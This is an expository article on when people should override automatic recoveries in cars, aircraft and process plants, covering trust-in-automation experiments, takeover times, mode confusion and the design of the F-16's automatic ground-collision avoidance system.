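# Human override of autonomous systems in abnormal situations: trust, understanding and danger

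## Automatic recovery and the ways a person can intervene

An automatic recovery is an action a machine takes by itself to return to a safe state after something goes wrong. Autopilots, spacecraft computers and car driving software all include automatic recoveries. In many of these systems, a person monitors the machine and can intervene. An override is a human action that stops, opposes or replaces what the automation is doing. Whether it takes effect depends on authority, meaning which command takes priority when the person's and the automation's conflict. Designers decide this in advance, and they have done so in very different ways.

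Engineers call the triggering event an off-nominal situation, meaning a state outside a system's normal operating conditions, such as a failed sensor, an imminent collision or a blocked road. *Improving Evaluation and System Design Through the Use of Off-Nominal Testing* (Foyle and Hooey, 2003) recommended testing new systems under unexpected conditions, because a design that does well in the laboratory may still fail in service. Such testing is difficult because, according to NASA's software engineering handbook, engineers often treat off-nominal behaviour as an afterthought, project documents tend to describe its causes and the proper response vaguely or not at all, and nobody can list all the causes beforehand.

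The handbook classifies a system's behaviour by whether it works and whether the requirements specify it. Behaviour that works but isn't specified counts as a "good surprise", and a crash with no specified response counts as a bad one. An engineer can check the requirements, but a pilot or driver usually cannot. To someone who has never read them, a correct, fully documented recovery may look exactly like a fault.

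### A recovery from start to finish

Automatic emergency braking in a car is one of the simplest automatic recoveries. In an illustrative case, a car is moving at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) towards a stationary van. In the detection step, radar and a camera measure the gap and the closing speed. At 25 metres, the software computes that impact is 1.8 seconds away and sounds a warning, which completes the step.

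The software next chooses a response. It can brake at once, or wait in case the driver brakes or steers round the van. A car that slows at 8 metres per second squared needs v²/2a to stop, here about 12 metres, so the software can wait until the gap has shrunk to 14 metres, but not much longer. It then applies the brakes fully, and the car stops about 2 metres short of the van. Finally, the software releases the brakes and hands control back to the driver. A driver who took 1.2 seconds after the warning to start braking equally hard would have had only 8 metres left, and would have hit the van at about 28 km/h.

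Many cars let the driver cancel automatic braking by pressing hard on the accelerator. Suppose the car brakes when the road looks empty. The radar may have picked up a steel plate in the road surface, in which case cancelling is right, since a needless hard stop risks a collision from behind. Or a child may have stepped out on the side where the driver was not looking. The driver has less than two seconds to tell which has happened, and the view through the windscreen may be the same in both cases.

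SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) leaves emergency braking out of its scale because the intervention is momentary and does not change the driver's role. Level 0 has no driving automation, and at Levels 1 and 2 a driver must supervise continually. At Level 3, the system drives under defined conditions, but a person must take over after an alert or an evident malfunction. At Level 4, no person has to drive to keep the risk down under defined conditions, and Level 5 extends this to wherever a human could drive.

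Handing back control makes no sense when nobody in the car is ready to take it. After a malfunction, a Level 4 car instead manoeuvres to a "minimal risk condition", a stopped or otherwise stable state, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of automation*. A stable state can still be unsafe, as when a car stops in a live traffic lane. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) argued that when software cannot find a suitable position for a car that otherwise works, the driving system itself has failed.

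### Five kinds of intervention

"Stepping in" covers actions that have little in common mechanically. The most useful way to separate them is by what each leaves running.

| Intervention | Example | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a question from the system | A driverless car stops behind a delivery truck, and a person elsewhere confirms that it may go round | All of it; the car still works out its own path and speed |
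| Changing the mode | A pilot switches an autopilot from holding altitude to descending | All of it, with a new goal or new rules |
| Opposing the controls | A driver pulls the wheel against a lane-keeping motor that is still on | All of it, still steering for the old target |
| Switching off the system or one of its sensors | A driver turns off emergency braking, or a crew disconnects a faulty speed sensor | Everything else, including functions that relied on the missing part |
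| Taking over completely | A driver disengages the driving automation and steers and brakes by hand | None of the automatic driving, though separate protections may stay on |

Opposing the controls differs from the other ways to intervene because it leaves two controllers acting on one machine. Unless the designers made the software recognise the person's push as a command, it treats the push as a disturbance to correct, like a gust of wind. The harder the person pushes, the more correction builds up in the opposite direction.

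A person who switches off a sensor to remove one bad reading may also change how the rest of the machine responds, because control software often behaves differently when it loses an input. Even after a person takes over completely, some automation usually remains active. SAE International notes that crash-avoidance features may be present in vehicles at any level of automation, so a car may still brake by itself after the driver disengages the automatic steering.

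Ways of intervening differ as much in what the person must know as in how they work. Someone who tells a car that it may pass a truck needs to know one fact about the road, while someone who takes over completely needs to know the speed, the position, the state of the machine and the cause of the trouble all at once, usually at a difficult moment.

Designers can also leave out a means of intervening. In June 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, proposed letting manufacturers omit the brake pedal from automated vehicles that have no manual driving controls. According to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), one argument for doing so is that a passenger could press the pedal by accident or on purpose and interfere with the driving system.

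### Supervising instead of controlling

Supervisory control means setting goals for a machine, watching it pursue them and stepping in when necessary. Pilots are the standard example. *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems* (Xu, Dainoff and colleagues, 2021) describes how the autopilot changed pilots' job from flying the aircraft directly to managing the automation that flies it. According to the paper, pilots must still take over immediately in abnormal situations that the autopilot was not designed to handle.

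Modes are among the worst difficulties in supervising automation. A mode is a setting that determines how the automation responds to a given input. In many cars, pressing one cruise-control button raises the set speed by a notch when cruise control is active, but returns the car to the last speed in memory when it is on standby. A driver who brakes to 50 km/h on an exit ramp and forgets that braking put the system on standby may press the button for a small increase and feel the car accelerate sharply towards the stored 110 km/h.

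That surge is an automation surprise, meaning behaviour that the operator did not expect and cannot immediately explain. For some seconds before it, the driver had been wrong about what the system was set to do, though nothing in the car had broken. Sarter and Woods, in *How in the world did we ever get into that mode*, attribute such errors to the demands that flexible systems place on their supervisors. Each added option requires the supervisor to know more about the system, choose the mode that suits the situation and keep track of which one is active. When designers add modes without helping people meet those demands, errors follow. An abnormal event makes this worse, since the automation may change mode by itself just as the person's attention goes elsewhere.

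A supervisor can also lose track of the machine without confusing its modes. Operators are "out of the loop" when they have been monitoring a system instead of controlling it and no longer know its state. Endsley (2018), in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, writes that such operators are slow to notice that something is wrong, work out what the system is doing and take over by hand. Endsley traces the condition to lapses of vigilance, misplaced trust, poorer feedback from the machine and the passive way people process information when they only watch. Endsley also describes an "automation conundrum", in which the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its overseers are to know what matters and be able to take over when they must.

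### Bainbridge's ironies

The conundrum restates an argument that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made about chemical plants, power stations and flight decks more than three decades earlier. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that the designer regards the human operator as unreliable and tries to remove them from the system, but still leaves the operator the tasks that cannot be automated. These are the rare and difficult cases, and automation has taken away the easy, everyday work through which people used to learn how to handle them.

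Manual skill is the first ability to decline. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new level smoothly in a few actions, while a novice overshoots repeatedly. Because physical skills decay without use, an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice again. Such an operator cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from a clumsy correction. The operator also has to take over when something is probably wrong with the process, which requires more skill than usual.

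Knowledge fades in a similar way, since people recall more easily what they use often. Operators learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result, which classroom teaching does not replace. They also need a current picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who must take over in seconds does not have that time. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills.

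Bainbridge thought the weakest part of the arrangement was relying on a person to watch and call for help. Research on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can detect problems instead, but somebody then has to notice when the alarms fail. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so that no trend shows until the process is beyond control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Bainbridge also called checking the computer's decisions "an impossible task", because the owners installed the computer to decide faster than a person and weigh more factors. A person therefore cannot check its decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

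Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the largest investment in training. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response rather than leaving the final say to a person. If engineers cannot provide that response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge argued, they should not build the process.

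Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* is a short argument drawn from other people's studies, mostly of process plants, and it does not apply equally well to every job. In *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, Alexander, Herbert and Kelly point out that pilots and air traffic controllers avoid much of the control-room problem because their work is busy and interactive. They expected the problem to be severe for supervisors of uncrewed aircraft, who must act suddenly after long quiet periods. Bainbridge can also be misread as making a case against people. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) disputes the habit of treating variation in human performance as a liability, and argues that common remedies such as procedures, training and automation would not work without that variation. A person who can improvise is valuable when a fault occurs that the designers did not foresee.

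### Trust, and two ways to be wrong

A supervisor who cannot verify what the automation is doing must decide on some other basis whether to let it continue. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, argued that this basis is largely trust, which they defined as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation marked by uncertainty and vulnerability. They distinguished trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. A person may trust a system but not use it, because they lack time or because engaging it is too much trouble.

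Calibrated trust matches how reliable the automation is in the situation at hand. With overtrust, people rely on the system beyond its abilities. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Distrust leads people to reject help that would have served them, as some paper-mill operators did when they refused to use automatic controllers. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) gives the example of a driver who keeps hold of the wheel although the automation would, overall, drive more safely and efficiently.

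Lee and See observed that a person's trust in a system may or may not distinguish between its functions and modes. In ten thousand uneventful hours, a pilot learns how well an autopilot holds altitude, but almost nothing about how it behaves when a sensor fails. So a person may have good reason to trust a system's routine behaviour while only guessing at how it will recover.

A person can then make the mistake of overriding a recovery that is working or failing to override one that is not. Distrust makes the first error more likely and overtrust the second, but either can happen without misplaced trust. An operator who is out of the loop may not notice a bad recovery in time, or may not know which switch stops it. Workload also matters. Bainbridge quotes an earlier finding that people readily left assignment decisions to a computer when their workload was light, but overrode it much more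 often when their workload was heavy and they had the least time to check its decisions.

Designing to reduce one error can also increase the other. A large, obvious button that stops the machine instantly will help some people stop a faulty recovery but tempt others to cancel a sound one. The results are hard to count, too, because an override removes part of the evidence. Once the driver has cancelled the braking by pressing the accelerator, nobody can see where the car would have stopped.

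## Experiments on trust, understanding and taking over

In a laboratory, experimenters decide beforehand when the machine will fail, so they can tell a needless override from a necessary one. Several of the best-known experiments use a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Its pumps can run automatically or by hand, so the operator repeatedly chooses whether to leave the machine alone or step in.

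### Why operators switch to manual

In two experiments with a plant of this kind, Muir and Moray (1996, *Trust in automation. Part II*) asked operators to rate their trust in the automation and recorded how much they used it. Operators trusted automation that looked competent. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even a fault that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. They used the automation when they trusted it and preferred to work by hand when they didn't. They also watched trusted automation less, so an operator who trusts it enough not to cancel a sound recovery is also likely to notice a bad one late.

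When one function of a component misbehaved, operators trusted another function of the same component less, but they did not lose trust in a separate component of the plant. A driver who has felt a car wander under lane-keeping might likewise come to doubt its emergency braking, if the two seem to belong to one system.

Muir expected trust in a machine to grow as trust between people is thought to grow, resting first on predictability (the machine acts consistently), then on dependability (the operator can rely on the machine as a whole) and finally on faith (the machine will cope with situations it has not yet met). The results showed the reverse order, with faith the best predictor of trust at the start. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) repeated the experiment with a reprogrammed plant and 12 male students, and found that dependability predicted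 trust best throughout. An operator's faith in a machine, or general impression that it is dependable, is not evidence about a recovery the operator has never seen.

Lee and Moray followed trust from trial to trial in a 1992 experiment that Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, describe in detail. The plant had two pumps and a heater, each of which the operator could set to automatic or manual. Over three days, operators ran 10 practice trials and 50 experimental ones, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each. A pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose gently while the pump worked and fell sharply on those two trials. Lee and Moray fitted a model in which trust depends on the trust that came before it, on the plant's output and on whether a fault has occurred. In simplified form:

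trust now = a × trust on the last trial + b × output − c × fault

The weight a determines how much of one trust rating carries over to the next. If a is 0.6 and a fault lowers the rating by 3 points, the next rating is still 1.8 points lower than it would have been, and the one after that about 1.1 points lower, even if the pump works perfectly in the meantime.

An operator's decision to take over depends on self-confidence as well as trust. In later work, Lee and Moray found that people compare their trust in the automation with their confidence in their own manual control, and leave the machine on automatic unless their self-confidence is higher. Two people with identical, well-calibrated trust in an autopilot may therefore act differently in the same emergency. If an operator's manual skill decays through disuse, as Bainbridge warned, but their confidence does not, they may take over from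 a machine that is performing better than they would.

The evidence for this rule is fairly strong within the milk plant. John Lee's (1992) dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, whose committee Moray chaired, reports four experiments. A model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's standing preference for manual or automatic control accounted for between 61% and 87% of the variance in how much operators used the three automatic controllers. The standing preferences explain part of that variance, so the figures are weaker evidence of how well the model could predict a new operator's choices. The preferences did correspond to operators' general attitudes towards automation, though, and the model held up under different kinds of fault.

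Yang and colleagues doubt that trust and self-confidence are as separate as the rule assumes, because in their experiment the same advice changed people's trust by different amounts depending on whether they could have managed without it. In a process-control experiment reported in *The dynamics of trust*, people handed tasks to both automation and human partners according to how much they trusted them, but the link was weaker for human partners.

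### One failure outweighs several successes

Yang and colleagues used a picture-memory task instead of vehicles or plants, which let them collect many small failures. Seventy-five adults, with an average age of 23, looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each. In each of 40 trials, they then tried to pick the picture they had seen from a pair. They chose once unaided, received a recommendation from an automated aid, chose again, learned whether their final answer was correct and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the participant.

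| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

One piece of bad advice lowered trust about as much as two or three pieces of good advice raised it. Based on a simple average of the gains and losses, an aid has to be right about 73% of the time to keep trust steady. By the last trial, average trust was 57 among people with the 70% aid, 74 with the 80% aid and 82 with the 90% aid.

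The differences within each half of the table are smaller but more interesting for anyone designing a recovery. Trust fell by 5.0 points when bad advice led people to abandon a correct answer and by 3.7 when they ignored it, although the aid had made the same mistake. Good advice raised trust more when the person had initially been wrong. If this carries over to cars, emergency braking that stops for something the driver has already seen will raise trust only a little, and braking that misfires on an empty road will reduce trust less than the same fault with a lorry close behind. Neither change in trust would reflect how good the braking is. Applying the result to cars is a large assumption, since the only thing at stake in the experiment was a bonus of one to five dollars.

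People can also lose trust in a machine that behaves as its designers intended. A Level 3 car asks the driver to take over when it reaches its limits. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research in which the first such request strongly reduced drivers' trust, but trust rose again over later requests. According to Jieun Lee, Kraus et al. found a similar pattern, with trust dipping straight after the request and then continuing to rise. In contrast, trust in Lee and Moray's pumps did not return to its old level after a fault. This may be because a takeover request alerts the driver, whereas the pump malfunctioned without warning.

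Ayoub and colleagues then tested whether people's decisions follow their stated trust. They showed 42 university students clips of an automated car approaching a hazard, such as a broken-down truck or a pedestrian. In the first ten clips, the car always coped or always failed, depending on the group. In the next twenty, it failed one, four or six times. Each clip paused before the car acted, and the student said whether to take over. After seeing what the car did, the student could change the answer.

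The students' reported trust adjusted quickly to the car's real accuracy, however the session had begun, but their takeover decisions adjusted less well. Students who had started with ten failures made decisions that matched the car's actual performance less often than the other group did, and they were less likely to change their minds after watching the car cope or fail. A person may therefore report sensible trust in a questionnaire and still override the car because of distrust formed earlier.

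However, the scoring favors the trusting group. The car failed in at most six of the twenty clips, so a student who never took over would have scored 70%, 80% or 95%, depending on how often the car failed, despite letting every crash happen.

### Trust in a real aircraft

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, studied people whose own safety could depend on the automation, unlike that of participants watching a video. The Canadian company Ribbit had fitted a two-seat light aircraft with software that could taxi, take off, cruise and land, with a safety pilot on board or a remote pilot on the ground. The flight tests ran from 2021 to 2023 and produced about 200 hours of data. Three test engineers and two test pilots later reviewed recordings and drew two curves on a scale from 0 to 1. One curve showed how much they had trusted the system at each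 moment, and the other showed how much trust they had required to let it continue. The pilot intervened where required trust exceeded actual trust.

The trust required of the pilot was very low during taxiing, when the aircraft moves slowly and the task is simple. It rose during the take-off run as speed, vibration and workload increased, and the pilot's hand moved to hover over the disengage switch. Just after lift-off, any sudden nose-down movement raised the pilot's stress, even when it was safe. The requirement settled in cruise, where the software held its path more precisely than the test pilot and gave a smoother ride, so trust gradually rose. Landing demanded the most trust. Impatience could also raise the requirement, as well as danger. The software taxied gently, and a pilot with other things to test sometimes took over because it was too slow.

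This adds to Lee and Moray's comparison of trust with self-confidence. A person may take over because the situation has become more demanding, even if their trust in the machine has not changed. An abnormal event can increase the demands within seconds, too quickly for trust built up over hours of smooth cruising to change.

The 200 hours of flying are weaker evidence than they seem, because the crew made their ratings afterwards, partly by looking at when the pilot had disengaged the autopilot. It is therefore not surprising that the curves cross where the interventions happened. The analysis also covers normal flight, so it provides little evidence of what the same crew would require of a system recovering from a fault.

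### Recovering when the automation stops

An operator with perfectly calibrated trust may still not know enough to take over. In the mid-1990s, Endsley and a colleague automated a navigation task with an expert system and then made it fail. People with a poorer picture of the situation took longer to decide after the failure. How much of that picture they had lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the automation was working.

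In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) tested which parts of a control task people need to keep. They divided the task into four parts: monitoring the displays, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. Thirty people shared these parts with a computer in various ways, and the automation failed several times. While the automation worked, people gained most from having the computer carry out the actions, but giving up that part of the task also hurt their recovery after a failure.

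Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. A meta-analysis of 18 experiments found the effect to be general, though not overwhelming. The researchers ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and correlated that ranking with performance. A correlation of 1 means that more automation always went with better performance, and −1 means that it always went with worse. The average was +0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when people had to take over after a breakdown. In the few experiments that compared a system that only analysed information with one that also chose the action, the average after a breakdown was −0.90. This last figure rests on very little data, but it makes sense, because a person who still has to decide what to do must keep thinking about the state of the system.

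Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, suspected that the trade-off was limited to simple tasks. They had licensed nuclear operating crews carry out realistic procedures in a full-scale control-room simulator with different amounts of automation. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling failures, and it improved their awareness of the situation, the opposite of the prediction. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original analysis, responded in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They accepted that the amount of automation had made no difference in this experiment, but argued that the experiment had not tested the trade-off properly.

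Part of the difficulty is that "failure" can mean several things. The meta-analysis counted cases where the automation failed completely and the operator had to do its job by hand. That is the easiest kind of failure to handle, because the operator at least knows the machine has stopped. Automation that keeps running on a bad sensor reading, or in a mode nobody meant to select, gives no such signal.

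Modes have caused trouble outside the laboratory. Endsley lists the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 on its approach to Strasbourg as a possible case of mode confusion, in which the crew entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute instead of a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. At 150 knots, a 3.3-degree descent loses roughly 880 feet a minute, so the wrong mode would have turned almost the same entry into a descent nearly four times as fast. Endsley also lists a Boeing 737 that crashed on take-off from New York's LaGuardia airport in 1989 after somebody accidentally disarmed the autothrottle, which controls engine power. Both accidents fit Sarter and Woods's account of mode errors.

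### Taking back the wheel

Researchers can measure takeover time as the time until the driver touches the wheel or a pedal or switches the automation off. They can also measure the time until the driver controls the car as steadily as someone who had been driving all along. This second time can be much longer, but people often quote the first as though the driver had regained steady control by then.

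In one experiment, text messages told drivers to turn off an automated driving system. Drivers responded to an urgent alert in 2.3 seconds on average, or 2.1 seconds when there was also a threat outside the car. They took an average of 17 seconds to respond to a staged alert, which first told them to prepare for manual control, perhaps partly because it came with a countdown. Drivers seem to use spare time when they have it, so they may have needed less than 17 seconds to get ready. Those who responded to the urgent alert in about 2 seconds may not have been ready to take control.

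Drivers need longer to become ready to take over than to put their hands on the wheel. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 12 papers, reports that people often need about 27 seconds to recover from another task before taking over. At 110 km/h, a car covers 70 metres in 2.3 seconds and about 825 metres in 27. With five seconds' warning, a driver who responds as fast as those in the experiment would have hands on the wheel with more than two seconds to spare. A study that measured only that response would record a success, even though the driver would have had less than a fifth of the usual recovery time.

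A driver can take the wheel before regaining control of the car. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide, which leaves 85 centimetres on each side. If the driver grabs the wheel and turns the car one degree off course at 110 km/h, it drifts sideways at about half a metre per second and reaches the line in 1.6 seconds. A driver who has been steering corrects such an error without noticing it, but one who has just looked up from a phone has to see the drift, judge how much steering the car needs at that speed and avoid overcorrecting, perhaps while also looking for the reason for the alarm.

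How much drivers lose track of the situation depends on what they do while the car drives. A meta-analysis, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), found that drivers who took up other tasks knew less about the situation than manual drivers did, both with adaptive cruise control, which manages only speed and distance, and with highly automated driving. A driver using cruise control still has to watch the road, while a driver in a highly automated car can look away for long periods. Results conflict for partial automation, which also steers but requires constant supervision. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road while others did not, and that findings on mental workload are similarly split.

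Handovers are also a weak point at sea. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, reviewed 100 studies of autonomous ships, whose operators mostly sit in control centres on shore. Unsafe actions by those operators clustered in handovers and emergencies. Staff who supervise several driverless cars at once may likewise have to work out the situation again each time they switch cars.

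### Displays that show what the machine intends

If people override automation because they cannot tell what it is doing, a display that shows them should help. Designers call this transparency, but Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, point out that the word has two opposite meanings. In some fields, a transparent system works so smoothly that the user does not notice it. In research on human operators, a transparent system shows its goals, workings and limits. Skraaning and colleagues suggest the word "apparency" for the second meaning.

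Skraaning and colleagues reviewed tests of a model from a US military laboratory that specifies, level by level, what an automated agent should disclose. More disclosure only sometimes improved task performance, and it mostly left workload unchanged. Trust rose convincingly in some experiments, but in another it rose only during particular blocks of trials. Any gains in situation awareness were small, and one experiment found none. Designers also displayed different information for the same level, so a poor result may be due to the display rather than the model.

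The evidence does not show that such displays reliably improve either trust or decisions. None of these measures alone shows whether people step in at the right moments. A proper test would mix sound automatic actions with faulty ones, and count how many faulty ones people stop and how many sound ones they leave alone.

Sound recoveries that drivers leave alone and faulty ones that they stop have to be counted separately. Suppose a car makes 100 automatic recoveries, of which 90 are sound and 10 are faulty. Without a display, drivers leave 70 of the sound ones alone and stop 7 of the faulty ones, which makes 77 correct decisions. With a display, they trust the car more, so they leave 80 sound recoveries alone but stop only 4 faulty ones. The total rises to 84 because drivers are readier to let the car act, not because their judgement has improved, and three more faulty recoveries run to the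 end. Whether the display does more good than harm depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

Several papers from 2025 focus more on time than on how much to disclose, though they offer reviews and frameworks rather than new experiments. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, work through an invented case in which software advises an air traffic controller on where to fit an unplanned landing into the queue. The advice has no benefit if the controller cannot understand it in time. After a few such failures, the controller may stop reading the advice or start following it without understanding it. Even an accurate explanation can cause both errors. Zhang and colleagues propose software that estimates the operator's mental state and adjusts what it explains and when. This is sensible in principle,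 but it gives the operator one more piece of automation to understand.

Saghafian and colleagues distinguish transparency from oversight because an overseer needs both to understand the system and to have the power to stop it, reverse its decisions or change its settings. A display that explains the system in time can provide the understanding but not the power to act on it.

### What simulators leave out

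Simulators cannot reproduce fear, and the test flights suggest that this matters. To measure how an aircraft responds to its controls, a pilot or the software has to rock it back and forth at a range of frequencies, which feels something like a rollercoaster. Wang and colleagues report that their pilots tolerated bigger and faster movements when they were flying than when the software was, although they knew that the software had finer control. An experiment on a laboratory screen would not have revealed this. People who have let a machine fly them out of danger, such as F-16 pilots whose aircraft automatically recovered when about to hit the ground, are best placed to say how it feels.

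Rare events are hard to study in experiments because the experiment has to make them common. In the picture-recognition study, people with the least reliable aid met twelve failures in about nine minutes. Lee and Moray's operators met only two faults in 50 trials, but after the first they had reason to expect another. An afternoon's experiment can't reproduce the state of mind of a pilot who has flown ten thousand hours without seeing such a fault, so the laboratory figures probably overstate how alert people would be in service.

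Inexperience may push the results the other way. Most of the volunteers in these studies were students, including those in 14 of the 18 experiments behind the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning's licensed crews, who did not show the effect, had trained for years to handle plant failures and worked as a team. They had also practised holding off unnecessary interventions, which most experiments never test. Saghafian and colleagues cite research on the remote monitoring of ships in which skilled operators were better at this than others, even with several alarms going at once.

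## F-16 ground-collision avoidance: limiting what the pilot can override

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes the controls from the pilot and recovers the aircraft automatically. The US Air Force began installing it in September 2014 to keep pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground. A pilot may do this after losing track of which way is up, concentrating too hard on a target or blacking out in a tight turn. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

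*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student pilot over Arizona passed out in May 2016 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered the student over the radio three times to recover. At about the time of the third call, Auto-GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor understood the danger but could not move the student's controls. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) puts a pilot's incapacity after such a blackout at 28 seconds, long enough to fall about 25,000 feet at that rate of descent.

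### From terrain map to pull-up

Auto-GCAS contains no machine learning, as *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out. The pilot flies the aircraft while a comparatively simple program monitors the aircraft's position relative to the ground. Niedober, Ho and colleagues divide the system's work into five steps in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*. The system locates the aircraft on a stored terrain map, predicts its path, extracts a profile of the terrain nearby and checks whether the path meets that profile. If it does, the system flies a last-second recovery and then returns control to the pilot.

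The software simulates, about 12 times a second, the path the aircraft would follow if the software started its recovery now. It acts only when that path is about to touch the terrain, so it does not interrupt a dive towards a mountain while a pull-up would still clear the mountain. In the version that the Air Force tested in 1998, the simulation allowed for the fuel already burned, the weight and drag of the weapons, and the computer's processing delay.

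*Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a journalist's account of a flight in the 1998 test aircraft, describes the automatic recovery as experienced from the back seat. Five seconds before the recovery, two arrowheads appeared at the sides of the pilot's head-up display and moved towards each other. When they met, a voice called "Fly-up!" and the aircraft rolled towards wings-level at 180 degrees per second. It then pulled up at 5 g, with the load increasing by about 4 g per second. If the aircraft was upside down with its nose low, the autopilot first pushed at −1 g to bring the nose towards the sky. One such push sent a loose data cartridge through the cover of its case and into the canopy. When the flight path cleared the terrain, the voice announced "You got it!" and control returned to the pilot.

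Mark Skoog, the Air Force's test director, saw no reason to make the recovery gentle. Its only purpose was to save an aircraft that was about to crash, and the aircraft lost more height the longer it spent rolling.

### Why avoiding the ground comes third

The designers ranked three rules for Auto-GCAS. First, it must do no harm; second, it must not impede the pilot; and third, it must avoid collisions with the ground.

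The F-16 ground-collision avoidance system's first priority is to avoid causing harm, because nearly all flying is uneventful. A recovery based on a wrong position or a faulty map could fly a healthy aircraft with an alert pilot into a hillside. When the navigation data become too poor, the software goes into standby instead of acting on them.

The second rule concerns nuisance activations, meaning recoveries that start before the pilot considers them necessary. Pilots can switch Auto-GCAS off, and it can't prevent crashes while it is off. If one version could prevent 98 of every 100 crashes but activated early so often that pilots left it off on half their flights, it would prevent only 49. A version that waited longer and could prevent only 90 would prevent all 90 if pilots always left it on.

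According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the F-16 had acquired six earlier warning systems, but its accident rate per flight hour had not changed. Some pilots could not respond because they were unconscious or disoriented. Others had received so many premature warnings that they ignored the systems or turned them off. Automatic recovery could help pilots who were unable to respond, but it made premature activation a worse problem, because a false alarm would now trigger a violent manoeuvre instead of a warning sound.

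The second rule sometimes removes protection. In early flight tests, the terrain scan picked up canyon walls beside the aircraft and kept pilots from flying as low as they wanted. The engineers changed the software to narrow its scan when a pilot was deliberately flying low. This reduced the unwanted interference, but it also left some terrain out of the comparison.

### The nuisance budget

To obey the second rule, the engineers needed to know when an automatic recovery would be too early. Previous efforts had tried to define that point in feet above the ground, but the Auto-GCAS team defined it in seconds and measured it in flight in 1997.

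Test pilots flew towards terrain from different angles and started a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had accidentally started sooner or later than they meant to. From these runs the team derived a "nuisance budget" of 1.5 seconds, the time between the moment when pilots no longer consider a recovery premature and the last moment when an aggressive recovery would still clear the ground.

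Those 1.5 seconds have to cover every uncertainty in the calculation. The map may be slightly wrong, the navigation system may misplace the aircraft, and the aircraft may be less responsive than the simulation predicts. Engineers would normally add a generous safety margin for such errors, but here a margin of more than 1.5 seconds would bring back the nuisances.

The budget refers to a much earlier moment than 1.5 seconds before impact, although people often confuse the two. An aircraft in a steep dive 1.5 seconds from the ground cannot be saved, because the pull-up takes longer than that.

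Sources also differ on when the system acts. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* (Koltai, Ho and colleagues) states that it starts the recovery with 1.5 seconds left. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, as saying 0.25 to 0.8 seconds. Burns was describing the system the Air Force had fielded, so her figures are the better guide to F-16s in service. The 1.5 seconds is best understood as the earliest start that pilots would accept.

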